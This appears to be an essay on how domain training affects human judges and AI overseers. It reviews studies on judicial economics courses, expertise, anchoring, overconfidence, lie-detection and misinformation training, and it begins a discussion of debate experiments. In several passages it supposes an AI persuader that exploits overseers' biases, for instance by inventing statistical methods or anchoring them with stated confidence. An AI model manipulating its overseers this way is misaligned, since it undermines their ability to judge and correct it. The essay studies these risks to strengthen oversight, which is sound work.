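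The organisers had a similar choice over what to teach. They invited both liberal and conservative economists, but George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that the liberals mostly spoke on topics they did not know well. Paul Samuelson usually discussed personal investment, and Orley Ashenfelter explained how climate predicts the price of wine, then held a tasting. Conservative instructors taught their material more emphatically. A judge could learn from such a course how regulation backfires and much less about when it works.

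This would affect a judge in the same way as the bookkeeper's rule about control groups. Each lesson is sound, but together they give the judge more reasons to doubt one side than the other. The effect on sentencing suggests that a course can also influence decisions on subjects it hardly covers. Court judges became more likely to send people to prison, although criminal law was not a main part of the curriculum. The increase was clearest for crimes other than drug offences, and Milton Friedman began his lectures at the institute by arguing for the legalisation of recreational drugs.

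After the programme, the centre kept sending judges material and inviting them to events. Republican appointees who had attended were also more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. Some of the change in rulings may therefore have come from new contacts rather than the lessons. A training programme for AI overseers could have the same side effect if its instructors kept advising them on difficult cases.

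### The case for the courses

A shift in one direction doesn't prove that judgement got worse. If court judges had been overlooking the costs of regulation, learning to count them would make rulings both more accurate and more conservative. Sixteen extra votes against agencies in every hundred cases could be corrections, new errors or a mix of both. We can't tell which from the average shift, because nobody knows which agencies deserved to win. More discerning judges would vote more often against agencies with weak cases, but no more often against those with strong ones.

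A court judge without economic training isn't neutral either. Antitrust law already requires court judges to decide whether a business practice harms competition, and Baye and Wright find it hard to imagine how anyone could do that from precedent and intuition alone. If Cao is right about law schools, where many court judges studied decades earlier determined whether they reached the bench with an economic outlook.

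A 2025 essay on Econlib, whose author had attended a sister programme for economics professors, defends the courses for making expert evidence understandable. Court judges who know some economics can learn from an expert instead of taking the testimony on faith. The essay also points out that the judges who attended included appointees of both parties and that the organisers did not select them. The Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a Democratic appointee, praised the institute for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses".

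This is the best argument for domain training in general, but there is little direct evidence that the courses had this effect. Attendees used no more statistical language than before, and later opinions did not cite their work more often. One appeal judge wrote that the institute gave him "a principled basis for deciding close cases". That could have made his decisions more accurate, or only made him more confident in them.

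Disclosure is the main safeguard that the US courts have adopted. Since 2007, the *Guide to Judiciary Policy* has included a disclosure policy for privately funded seminars. According to U.S. Courts, an organisation that offers a federal judge more than $525 towards attending must disclose its finances and programme, and the judge must report attending. Compliance has been patchy. NCJA's *Federal Judges Lax With Luxury Travel Disclosure, Investigation Finds* summarises an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, which found nearly 40 occasions on which judges attended events at luxury resorts without reporting them within the required 30 days.

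Disclosure shows who paid for a course and what it covered, but not whether it made anyone's rulings more accurate. AI developers can check this more directly than courts can, by testing overseers on questions with known answers, with each side right equally often.

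## Does expertise reduce bias and overconfidence?

Experience makes some professionals accurate, but it makes others confident without making them accurate. A doctor who has read drug trials for ten years should be harder to mislead about migraine tablets than a bookkeeper who took a one-day course, but this depends on what the doctor learned in those years.

### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions under severe time pressure, while Daniel Kahneman studied professionals whose confident judgements were often wrong. They spent several years trying to pin down their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, sets out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The field must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance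 to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses who care for very sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. They then wrote a programme that taught the cues to new nurses. This is about the best case for domain training, since the cues are real and no one is faking the symptoms. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information.

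Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the task an expert performs. He found skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and court judges. Experts did better when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and what they judged was stable.

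Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, where someone is trying to deceive the auditor. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. It encourages overconfidence, because people who have earned their confidence at one task carry it over to another.

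Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting shows how badly experts can do when the conditions are missing. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert barely beat random guessing and did slightly worse than a formula that always predicted more of the same. The experts were also overconfident. Events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time, according to an interview with Tetlock published by Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

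Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts in this study still forecast better than other people, although people often take the study to show that expertise is worthless. Gardner and Tetlock think the value of knowledge levels off early, at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that doctorates and professorships add almost nothing. If judging AI arguments is similar, a short course might give an overseer most of the benefit of knowledge.

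Tetlock found that how experts thought mattered more than their qualifications. Those he called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to every question, were more confident and less accurate than the others, whom he called foxes. A bookkeeper who rejects every study without a control group is behaving like a hedgehog, so a course might do better to teach several rules that sometimes conflict.

### Do AI arguments meet the conditions?

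Some errors, such as wrong sums, misquoted sources and code that doesn't run, have recognisable signs, and an overseer can quickly find out whether she judged them correctly. She could become good at spotting them the way the nurses did.

Other arguments fail the first condition, because cues stop being reliable once a persuader adapts to them. Chess players become highly skilled even though their opponents adapt, but every game ends with a clear result, while an overseer may never learn which of the arguments she accepted were misleading.

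Feedback seems to make a large difference even to people with no expertise. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews experiments in which laypeople predicted whether offenders would reoffend. Participants did fairly well in a study where they learned immediately whether each prediction was right, and considerably worse in studies where they did not. Other differences between the studies may have contributed to this gap.

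Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling each patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which infected them. An overseer's verdicts could similarly seem to confirm themselves. Training a model on her approvals makes the arguments she accepts more common, so she may come to see them as normal.

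Developers can give overseers proper feedback by having them practise on questions with known answers. This risks fractionated expertise, where an overseer becomes skilled at checkable questions and then feels just as sure about questions that nobody can check.

These conditions apply to intuition, but an overseer can also work through an argument deliberately. She doesn't need thousands of examples to redo a calculation, though she has to remember to redo it. In an early experiment, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked statisticians and other experts in research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes for realistic studies. The experts knew the relevant rules but chose badly when they relied on intuition. Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to calculate sample sizes instead.

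### Irrelevant numbers

Experts could still be useful judges if their knowledge protected them from irrelevant influences. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly with anchors, which are numbers that shift later estimates towards them. In the classic demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

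*Anchoring and Adjustment*, by Plous, describes an experiment in which Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) tested estate agents in Tucson, Arizona. The agents spent twenty minutes looking round a house and received ten pages of information about it and neighbouring houses. The information was the same for every agent except for the listing price, which ranged from $119,900 to $149,900. An official appraisal, which the agents did not see, valued the house at $135,000.

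Agents who saw the lowest listing price valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw the highest valued it at $128,754. The $30,000 difference in listing price therefore moved their valuations by $14,550, or 49% of that difference. Most of the shift came from the lowest price, since the other three produced valuations within $4,000 of each other. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their three main considerations.

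A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found a stronger influence on estate agents, at 67%. However, a listing price usually carries some information about what a house is worth, so it is reasonable to give it some weight.

Experts can be influenced even by a number they have no good reason to use, such as a throw of the dice. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German junior lawyers read the case of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. Each lawyer threw dice to set the prosecutor's sentencing demand, and the dice were loaded to give either three or nine months. The lawyers then gave average sentences of about eight months when the demand was nine months and five months when it was three, although 79% of them later said the throw was irrelevant to their decision.

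The table gives the size of this effect and others as d, the difference between two groups' average answers, measured in standard deviations. The figures come from Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues' meta-analysis of 29 studies, *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*. Effects tend to be larger when researchers compare a high anchor with a low one than when they compare an anchor with none.

| Source of the number | Who decided | Comparison | d |
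|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's question | 42 legal professionals | high or low anchor | 0.83 |
| Demand described as random | 39 legal professionals | high or low anchor | 0.71 |
| Throw of the dice | 52 junior lawyers | high or low anchor | 0.80 |
| *Average of all such studies* | laypeople and professionals | high or low anchor | 0.91 |
| Defendant's meritless objection | 116 court judges | anchor or none | 0.42 |
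| Award on a television court show | 82 administrative law judges | anchor or none | 0.69 |
| Bankruptcy case | 103 bankruptcy judges | anchor or none | 0.37 |
| *Average of all such studies* | laypeople and professionals | anchor or none | 0.58 |

The famous dice result is uncertain. With 52 participants, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects from many fields, found a strong average effect that survived correction for publication bias, but smaller or no effects when the anchor was a random number. The experiments with plausible anchors, such as a listing price or a prosecutor's demand, are therefore better evidence that experts are vulnerable, and they are also closer to what an AI persuader would do.

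### Court judges and specialists

The table's figures for court judges, administrative law judges (who decide disputes inside government agencies) and bankruptcy judges come from experiments by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, who have tested hundreds of American judges at conferences. The meta-analysis includes nine of their comparisons, with an average effect of 0.53, close to the 0.58 for all studies with a control group. Bystranowski and colleagues expected legal professionals to resist anchors better than laypeople, but found only preliminary evidence that legal expertise affects how strong the anchoring effect is.

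Court judges did better on some other biases. In the team's first study, 167 federal magistrate judges seemed less susceptible than other groups to framing, reacting differently to the same choice depending on whether it is described as a gain or a loss. They were also less likely to ignore how common something is when judging how probable it is. They did no better with anchors or hindsight, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened.

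Bankruptcy judges specialise in one kind of case, so studying them can help test whether specialisation reduces bias. Anchors and framing still influenced their decisions, but a debtor's race or apology had no detectable effect. The anchoring effect (0.37) was smaller than average, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that specialisation helped. Generalist judges did not decide the same cases, so specialisation may also not explain why race and apology had no detectable effect.

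### Why knowledge may not protect against anchors

An anchor may work by bringing certain facts to mind. A lawyer considering a long sentence looks for reasons why it might be right, and those reasons are still fresh when she chooses her own sentence. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes a test of this idea in which lawyers threw the dice and then sorted words into incriminating and exculpatory ones. Those who had thrown a high number recognised the incriminating words faster. An experienced lawyer knows more facts of both kinds, so she can find at least as many reasons for a high number as a beginner can.

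In another experiment, an anchor influenced lawyers with experience of criminal cases as much as lawyers without it. The experienced lawyers felt more certain of the sentences they chose, but certainty was unrelated to how much the anchor influenced them. A developer would therefore not reduce this bias by giving extra weight to confident experts.

Englich also reports a study in which she and a colleague gave legal professionals either three strong or three weak defence arguments, along with a high or low demand from the prosecutor. The participants could tell the strong arguments from the weak ones, but only the prosecutor's demand had a detectable effect on their sentences. Like the mock jurors who recognised a poor police procedure but convicted anyway, they did not apply what they knew to their decision.

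Anchors may matter less in a debate, where the judge chooses a side instead of a number. They could matter more when an overseer scores an answer out of ten or estimates the chance that it is right, especially if the system's output already includes a confidence of 95%. Changing the order of the arguments may also reduce anchoring. In one of Englich's experiments, the prosecutor's demand had no anchoring effect when the defence made its recommendation first.

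### Confidence after a little learning

The bookkeeper is a beginner, and beginners can become overconfident after a little practice. In *Overconfidence Among Beginners*, Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning (2018) had people learn to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms, with feedback after each case. The learners were not overconfident at the start. After a few cases they formed theories about which symptoms mattered, many of them wrong, and their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Their confidence then levelled off while their accuracy slowly improved, but later it began to rise again.

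Sanchez and Dunning found a similar pattern in surveys of financial knowledge. People's ratings of their own knowledge rose sharply in young adulthood, while their actual knowledge grew slowly throughout adulthood. However, the surveys compared people of different ages and did not follow anyone as they learned.

A course could cause the same surge, but it might also prevent it, because a good teacher can supply correct theories and show where they fail, whereas the learners in the experiment had to invent their own. The result is most worrying for training that consists of a few practice cases, since that training would end just when confidence most exceeds skill.

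### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

The Dunning–Kruger effect, which people often confuse with this pattern, concerns differences between people rather than changes as they learn. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they compared with others. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice their mistakes.

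Critics reply that the same pattern can appear without any such lack of insight. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, while the top quarter, whose true average is the 87.5th, would underestimate themselves by 22.5. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, although poor performers would have no less insight than good ones. Luck adds to the pattern, because some people score low through bad luck and are better than their result suggests.

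If poor performers have less insight, their guesses should be less closely related to their scores than other people's. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) looked for this in 929 people who took an intelligence test and found little sign of it. They called the effect "(mostly) a statistical artefact" in their title.

The best reply comes from Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021), who repeated the grammar and logic tests with thousands of people and compared two statistical models of how they rated themselves. The model that fitted the data better allowed poor performers to be worse at telling whether an individual answer was right. The famous graph probably exaggerates the problem, but people with little skill do seem to find it somewhat harder to spot their own errors.

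In one of the original experiments, a little training improved poor performers' calibration. Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of their participants a short lesson in logic after a logic test. Poor performers who had the lesson became better at recognising which of their earlier answers were wrong, and rated their own ability lower, perhaps because the lesson gave them a way to check their work.

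### Feeling like an expert

Confidence can also grow without any increase in knowledge. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew various financial terms, some of which, such as "annualized credit", were made up. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance were more likely to claim to know the invented terms, even when the researchers controlled for actual knowledge. In another experiment, warning people that some terms were fictitious did not remove the link between feeling knowledgeable and claiming to know invented terms.

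Those results are correlations, but the researchers also ran an experiment in which some people took an easy geography quiz that made them feel knowledgeable. These people then claimed to recognise more places that do not exist. A course that ends with an easy test could have a similar effect on overseers, and an AI persuader could exploit it by citing an impressive-sounding statistical method that does not exist.

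Victor Ottati and colleagues (2015) proposed that feeling like an expert makes people more closed-minded, because society allows experts to be dogmatic. In several of their experiments, people who were led to feel expert reported being less open to other views. When Robert Calin-Jageman (2018) repeated some of the experiments, this "earned dogmatism" appeared with only some of the ways of making people feel expert. The evidence is therefore too weak to assume that training makes overseers closed-minded.

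### Knowledge and weak arguments

Real knowledge does seem to help people examine an argument. Wendy Wood, Carl Kallgren and Rebecca Preisler (1985) had people read a message about protecting the environment. Those who could recall little about the subject were more persuaded when the message was longer. Those who could recall more paid more attention to the quality of its arguments, and weak ones persuaded them less. This suggests that subject knowledge could protect overseers from AI systems that win approval by writing at length.

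Wood, Nancy Rhodes and Michael Biek (1995) reviewed research on "working knowledge", the facts and experiences that come to mind when someone thinks about a subject. They concluded that this knowledge enables people to examine a message but doesn't ensure that they do so fairly. Biek, Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1996) found that knowledgeable people with strong feelings about a subject used what they knew to defend their existing view, while those with weaker feelings were more even-handed. Knowledge may therefore help an overseer judge a migraine trial but make her harder to correct on a political question she feels strongly about.

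This research mostly compares people who already differ in knowledge, and informed people may also differ in other ways that affect the results. But it helps explain why expertise can look both protective and dangerous. People's knowledge affects how well they can test an argument, but feeling knowledgeable can affect whether they think they need to test it. A course can change both their knowledge and how knowledgeable they feel, and an easy course may change the feeling more. Knowledge also helps only if judges apply it to the decision. The lawyers who followed the prosecutor's number could recognise strong arguments but did not apply that knowledge when deciding.

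Researchers could separate the knowledge that judges gain from domain training from the confidence they gain by using invented terms, as Atir and colleagues did. Some of the arguments that judges evaluate could rely on a statistical method that doesn't exist. A judge who has gained knowledge should ask what the method is or look it up, while one who has mainly gained confidence may say that she has heard of it and accept the argument.

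## Which kinds of training improve judgement, and which only raise confidence?

Researchers have run controlled experiments on courses in spotting lies, recognising false news and reasoning about probability. These courses teach rules of thumb much like those an overseer might learn, and some have worked far better than others.

### Spotting lies

In *I'm Innocent!* (1999), Kassin and Fong had 16 people commit either a mock crime, such as shoplifting, or a similar but innocent act, and then deny any wrongdoing under interrogation. Forty observers watched the recordings and judged who was lying. Some had first learned cues from a popular American manual for police interrogators, such as avoiding eye contact or covering the mouth. The trained observers were less accurate than the untrained ones, yet more confident, and they gave more reasons for their judgements. The estimated loss of accuracy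 was large, at two-thirds of a standard deviation, but with so few observers the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice that.

In *He's Guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) measured discernment separately from the tendency to see guilt. They compared 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario with 20 trained and 20 untrained students. Each person judged eight suspects, half of them guilty. People with more training or experience were more likely to call a suspect a liar, but no better at telling liars from truth-tellers. The police were also more confident than the students. This matters because investigators use such judgements to decide whether to interrogate someone further.

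Most people are poor lie detectors, so training should have plenty of room to help. A 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly classify about 61% of truthful statements and 48% of lies, a d′ of about 0.23. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 experiments with 3,614 participants and found that training raised accuracy by a third of a standard deviation on average. In the 11 experiments that scored truths and lies separately, trained people caught more lies (a gain of 0.42 standard deviations) but recognised hardly any more truths (0.06).

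The gains depended heavily on what the course taught.

| Content of the course | Experiments | Average gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| What the person says (verbal content) | 7 | 0.65 |
| A mixture of methods | 9 | 0.34 |
| Behaviour and tone of voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| Feedback on verdicts, without cues | 4 | 0.19 |

Courses on verbal content taught people to examine the account they were given. Truthful accounts tend to be more detailed and more logically structured than lies, and honest people more often admit that they have forgotten something. Behaviour and tone of voice are weaker guides, and some courses told people to look for more of a behaviour that liars show less of. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues tested a tool that teaches people to recognise fleeting facial expressions. Among 90 participants, those who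 used the tool were no better at detecting lies than those who received bogus training or none.

The small gain from feedback alone disappears if one unusually successful experiment is left out. Learners in the feedback-only experiments found out whether each verdict was right, but not which signs they should have relied on. Courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect on average, while longer ones produced gains of 0.4 to 0.5.

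Verbal content courses could have succeeded partly by making people more willing to believe others, since most of them taught signs of truth. Jaume Masip and colleagues (2009) showed that even worthless cues can shift judgements this way. People called more statements lies after learning supposed signs of lying, and more statements true after learning supposed signs of truth. But in Hauch and colleagues' data, courses on signs of truth improved the recognition of truths by 0.78 and of lies by 0.25. Greater willingness to believe would have made people miss more lies, so these courses seem to have improved discernment as well, although only four experiments support this conclusion.

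The liars in these experiments did not adapt to the training, and in 19 of the 30 they had no particular incentive to succeed. Better-informed liars might have fooled even people who had taken the best courses. Aldert Vrij, Wendy Kneller and Samantha Mann (2000) explained the verbal criteria to some liars beforehand, and those liars' accounts scored about as well as truthful ones.

### Games against false news

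Courses on false news mostly teach people to recognise manipulation, whatever the subject. The best known is Bad News, an online game that more than a million people have played. Players spend about 15 minutes building a fake-news empire with six techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. Its developers call this inoculation, because exposure to a weak dose of misinformation is meant to help players resist stronger doses later. In the first evaluations, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before it.

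*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, using a measure of discernment that does not depend on how readily people accept news as true. The measure is, in effect, how often a person rates a true item above a false one. Discernment rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played the games and by 0.09 among people who played Tetris or did nothing, a difference that could easily be chance. Suspicion of all news rose by 0.57 in the first group and 0.16 in the second, a statistically significant difference.

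The original researchers had reason to think the game worked, because belief in false items often fell further than belief in true ones. But Higham has pointed out that greater suspicion alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a player accepts 90% of true headlines and 57% of false ones, then becomes more suspicious and accepts 80% and 40%. Belief falls 17 points for false headlines but only 10 for true ones, yet d′ is 1.10 both before and after.

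New data from Canada support the reanalysis. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), Graham, Skov and colleagues had four teams of undergraduates repeat one of the original studies with 353 students and more true tweets. After the game, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true ones by 0.51. The researchers could not tell whether players believed the tweets less or only used the rating scale differently.

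In the study that they repeated, Melisa Basol, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden (2020) also reported that Bad News made players more confident in their judgements, but only those players whose ratings had moved in the correct direction. The study focused on false tweets, so anyone who became more suspicious of everything would have moved in that direction. In the reanalysis of the same data, discernment did not measurably improve, so players may have gained confidence from becoming more suspicious.

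Van der Linden and others have since replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, praises the analysis for its open data and preregistration but notes that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If their false items were unrealistically easy to recognise as false, for example, pooling more experiments would not correct the problem.

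Another meta-analysis of similar size reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. It found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter about what they accepted as true, but no better at telling true information from false.

A recent trial also casts doubt on one of the strongest results in the game's favour. In an earlier study of 1,002 people in India, discernment rose by a moderate 0.45 standard deviations after Bad News. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so discernment may have risen only because the second set was easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and reversed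 the order for about half of them. Neither discernment nor suspicion changed significantly. The trial had no control group, used only two true headlines in each test, and was too small to rule out a slight benefit. Still, independent researchers have mostly found little or no gain from the game alone.

Extra suspicion is probably not a useful side effect of training people to spot false news, because it makes them doubt more true news, which is already their more common mistake. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) reviewed 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people already distinguish true from false news fairly well, but when they err, they tend to doubt true news more than they believe false news.

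### Adding feedback and incentives

Some of the game's developers have tried to fix it by adding practice. In the first experiment of *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (2024), Leder, Schellinger and colleagues had 191 people play Bad News and then rate 12 social media posts. Half of them were told after each post whether it was misinformation and which technique it used. A week later, everyone rated posts they had not practised on. Compared with players who got no feedback, the feedback group had become more sceptical of misinformation (by 0.56 standard deviations) and more trusting of real news (by 1.03).

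A good course should produce this change, though the test contained only three real posts. The exercise also gave praise only for ratings near the ends of the scale, which could have taught people to give more extreme answers. That would widen the gap between the average ratings of true and false posts even if people were no better at telling them apart. However, a second randomised experiment varied the type of feedback and again found a benefit, and the researchers report that signal detection analysis confirmed their results. In the first experiment, the feedback group did not feel more capable of spotting fake news than the other players, so their judgement seems to have improved without a rise in confidence.

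Seabrooke and colleagues call the gains from this research negligible, but they do not list the two randomised experiments. The effects they do list are small, from 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, and come from surveys inside the game, where the researchers could not randomly assign players to receive feedback.

Other evidence on feedback is less encouraging. *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) tested whether people could learn to tell true headlines from fake ones by practising on examples with feedback instead of learning explicit rules. Among the 282 participants, those who practised were no more discerning than those who played Bad News or did nothing. The meta-analysis of 30 experiments also found no significant benefit from feedback.

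Paying people for accuracy improved discernment in that meta-analysis, without making them stricter. Being paid doesn't teach anyone how to recognise false news, so some of their mistakes must have come from a lack of effort. A course may therefore appear to teach a skill when it only makes people try harder temporarily. Experimenters could check for this by paying both the trained and untrained groups for correct verdicts.

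### Forecasting training

In a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community began in 2011, volunteers for the Good Judgment Project estimated the probability of events such as elections, wars and economic changes. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned some volunteers to probability training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. The training improved both calibration and resolution. Resolution, the forecasting counterpart of discernment, is high when people give different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't.

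Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) studied the training over four years of tournaments. It took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in each year. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. For someone who always gave the actual outcome a probability of 55%, a 10% improvement would mean raising that figure to just over 57%. The gain was modest, but it lasted for months and applied to questions on many subjects.

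The trained forecasters may have improved partly by learning about politics as well as probability. Later versions of the course taught people, for example, to identify the most powerful actors and what they wanted. Chang and colleagues did not test these parts of the course separately, so the experiment can't show whether general reasoning or domain knowledge helped more.

### Lessons in statistics and bias

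A short statistics lesson can improve reasoning about subjects it never mentions. Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, which says that a large sample is usually a better guide than a small one. The lesson took about 25 minutes and used a general explanation, worked examples or both. Participants then answered questions about everyday situations, such as why an athlete who starts brilliantly often does less well later. Untrained people used statistical reasoning in about four in ten answers, while people given both the explanation and the examples used it in more than six in ten.

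People who learned from examples in one subject did about as well in others when tested straight away. In a later experiment, Fong and Nisbett (1991) tested some people after two weeks and found that the benefit had weakened, but not disappeared, in subjects the lesson had not covered. This is encouraging for overseers, who will often have to judge questions outside their training. However, the researchers scored how people reasoned and did not ask them to choose between a sound argument and a misleading one.

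Other training targets bias directly. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave people either a half-hour video or a computer game about biases such as anchoring and confirmation bias. The video reduced bias by at least 19%, both immediately and two months later. The game, which included practice and personal feedback, reduced it by at least 32% immediately and 24% after two months. These effects are larger than the research on expert judgement might suggest, since neither experience nor feeling certain protected lawyers from anchors.

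Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) then tested whether the training helped when nobody was thinking about bias. In their study, 290 graduate students worked on a business case about whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the better answer was to withdraw. Students took the training either before or after the case, depending on their timetable. Those who trained first were less likely to choose to race, and their written explanations suggested that they had looked harder for evidence against their first idea.

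This is good evidence that the training changed a decision outside the laboratory. But withdrawing was the cautious choice, so students who had only become more cautious would also have done better.

### Why some courses worked

The table compares the main programmes. The gains use different measures, so only their direction and rough size are comparable.

| Training | Length | Gain | Duration and transfer |
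|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detection from behaviour and voice | 5 minutes to 3 hours | small on average | little evidence |
| Lie detection from verbal content | 5 minutes to 3 hours | moderate | little evidence |
| Bad News alone | about 15 minutes | disputed, probably little or none | extra suspicion had faded after nine weeks without repeated tests |
| Bad News with explained feedback | 15 minutes plus 12 practice posts | better ratings of true and false posts | unpractised posts, one week later |
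| Probability training | under an hour | 6 to 11% better scores | new questions over several months |
| Law of large numbers | about 25 minutes | more statistical reasoning | other subjects, weaker after two weeks |
| Debiasing video or game | half an hour or more | at least 19% (video) or 32% (game) less bias | two months, and one business case |

The length of training explains little of this pattern, since a 25-minute statistics lesson seems to have done more good than many longer courses on detecting lies. Whether the lesson is true explains much more. Truthful accounts tend to contain more detail, but looking away is not a reliable sign of lying. The law of large numbers holds in every subject. By contrast, Seabrooke and colleagues point out that reputable newspapers also use polarising language, which the game Bad News presents as a sign of misinformation. A player who treats it as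 proof of falsehood will reject some accurate reports.

Many of the less successful courses also taught only what bad evidence looks like. Courses on signs of lying did not help people recognise truths, while courses on signs of truth seem to have helped them recognise both truths and lies. Bad News likewise teaches little about how to recognise reliable news. In the experiment reported in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson about accuracy helped people slightly in judging false statements against climate action, but not false statements in favour of it or true statements of either kind. The bookkeeper's course might therefore do more good if it covered sound studies, including ones that are convincing without a control group, as well as flawed ones.

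Feedback seems to help more when learners also know which cues to look for. Being told only "right" or "wrong" did little for people trying to detect lies, probably because each case contains many possible signs and the useful ones are weak. In three experiments that combined feedback with lessons on behavioural cues, the gains ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations. Leder's players had already learned six techniques from the game, and several types of feedback helped them, including marking each rating right or wrong. But teaching the law of large numbers and showing the debiasing video both helped without feedback. Forecasters gave probabilities and received scores that penalised overconfidence, which makes forecasting the best model here for training that aims to improve calibration. Most of the other experiments did not test calibration.

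None of these experiments let a persuader practise against trained people. The most successful training, in forecasting, was also tested in the easiest way, because world events do not adapt to forecasters. It is uncertain how much of the gain would remain against an AI system rewarded for winning.

Rules about how to reason may remain more useful against a persuader than rules about what a misleading argument looks like. A persuader can add detail to a false account or avoid emotional language, but it has less control over whether the judge looks for evidence against her first impression. Rules about reasoning still don't fully protect a judge who relies on the persuader for facts. Suppose the bookkeeper has learned to start from how often similar drugs succeed. An AI system arguing for the migraine tablet could suggest comparing it with drugs that regulators have approved, almost all of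 which passed their trials. She would need to know enough about medicine to ask instead about all the drugs that reached the same stage of testing, including those that failed.

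## How much does a debate judge need to know about the subject?

In a debate, the bookkeeper would not have to think of the failed drugs herself, because the opposing system would have every reason to mention them. She would only need to know enough to see that the objection was right. Researchers have studied how much knowledge that takes by using judges who either lacked a text that the debaters had read or could not solve the problem themselves.

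### Judges who could not read the story

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first experiments with stories. They asked people hard questions about short stories and showed them one or two rounds of argument for competing answers. The arguments did not make people significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests some reasons. The judges had 90 seconds with the story and may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments. They also could not question the debaters, who never had to defend a claim for long.

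In their own 2023 experiment, the same researchers did not let judges read the story at all. The stories were old science fiction, about 28,000 characters long, so judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposing answers. They could quote short passages, and highlighting showed the judge which words came from the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debating team.

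*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with AI. In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another copy, acting as judge, found most convincing. The first two rows of the table come from the 2023 experiment and the last two from Khan's. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

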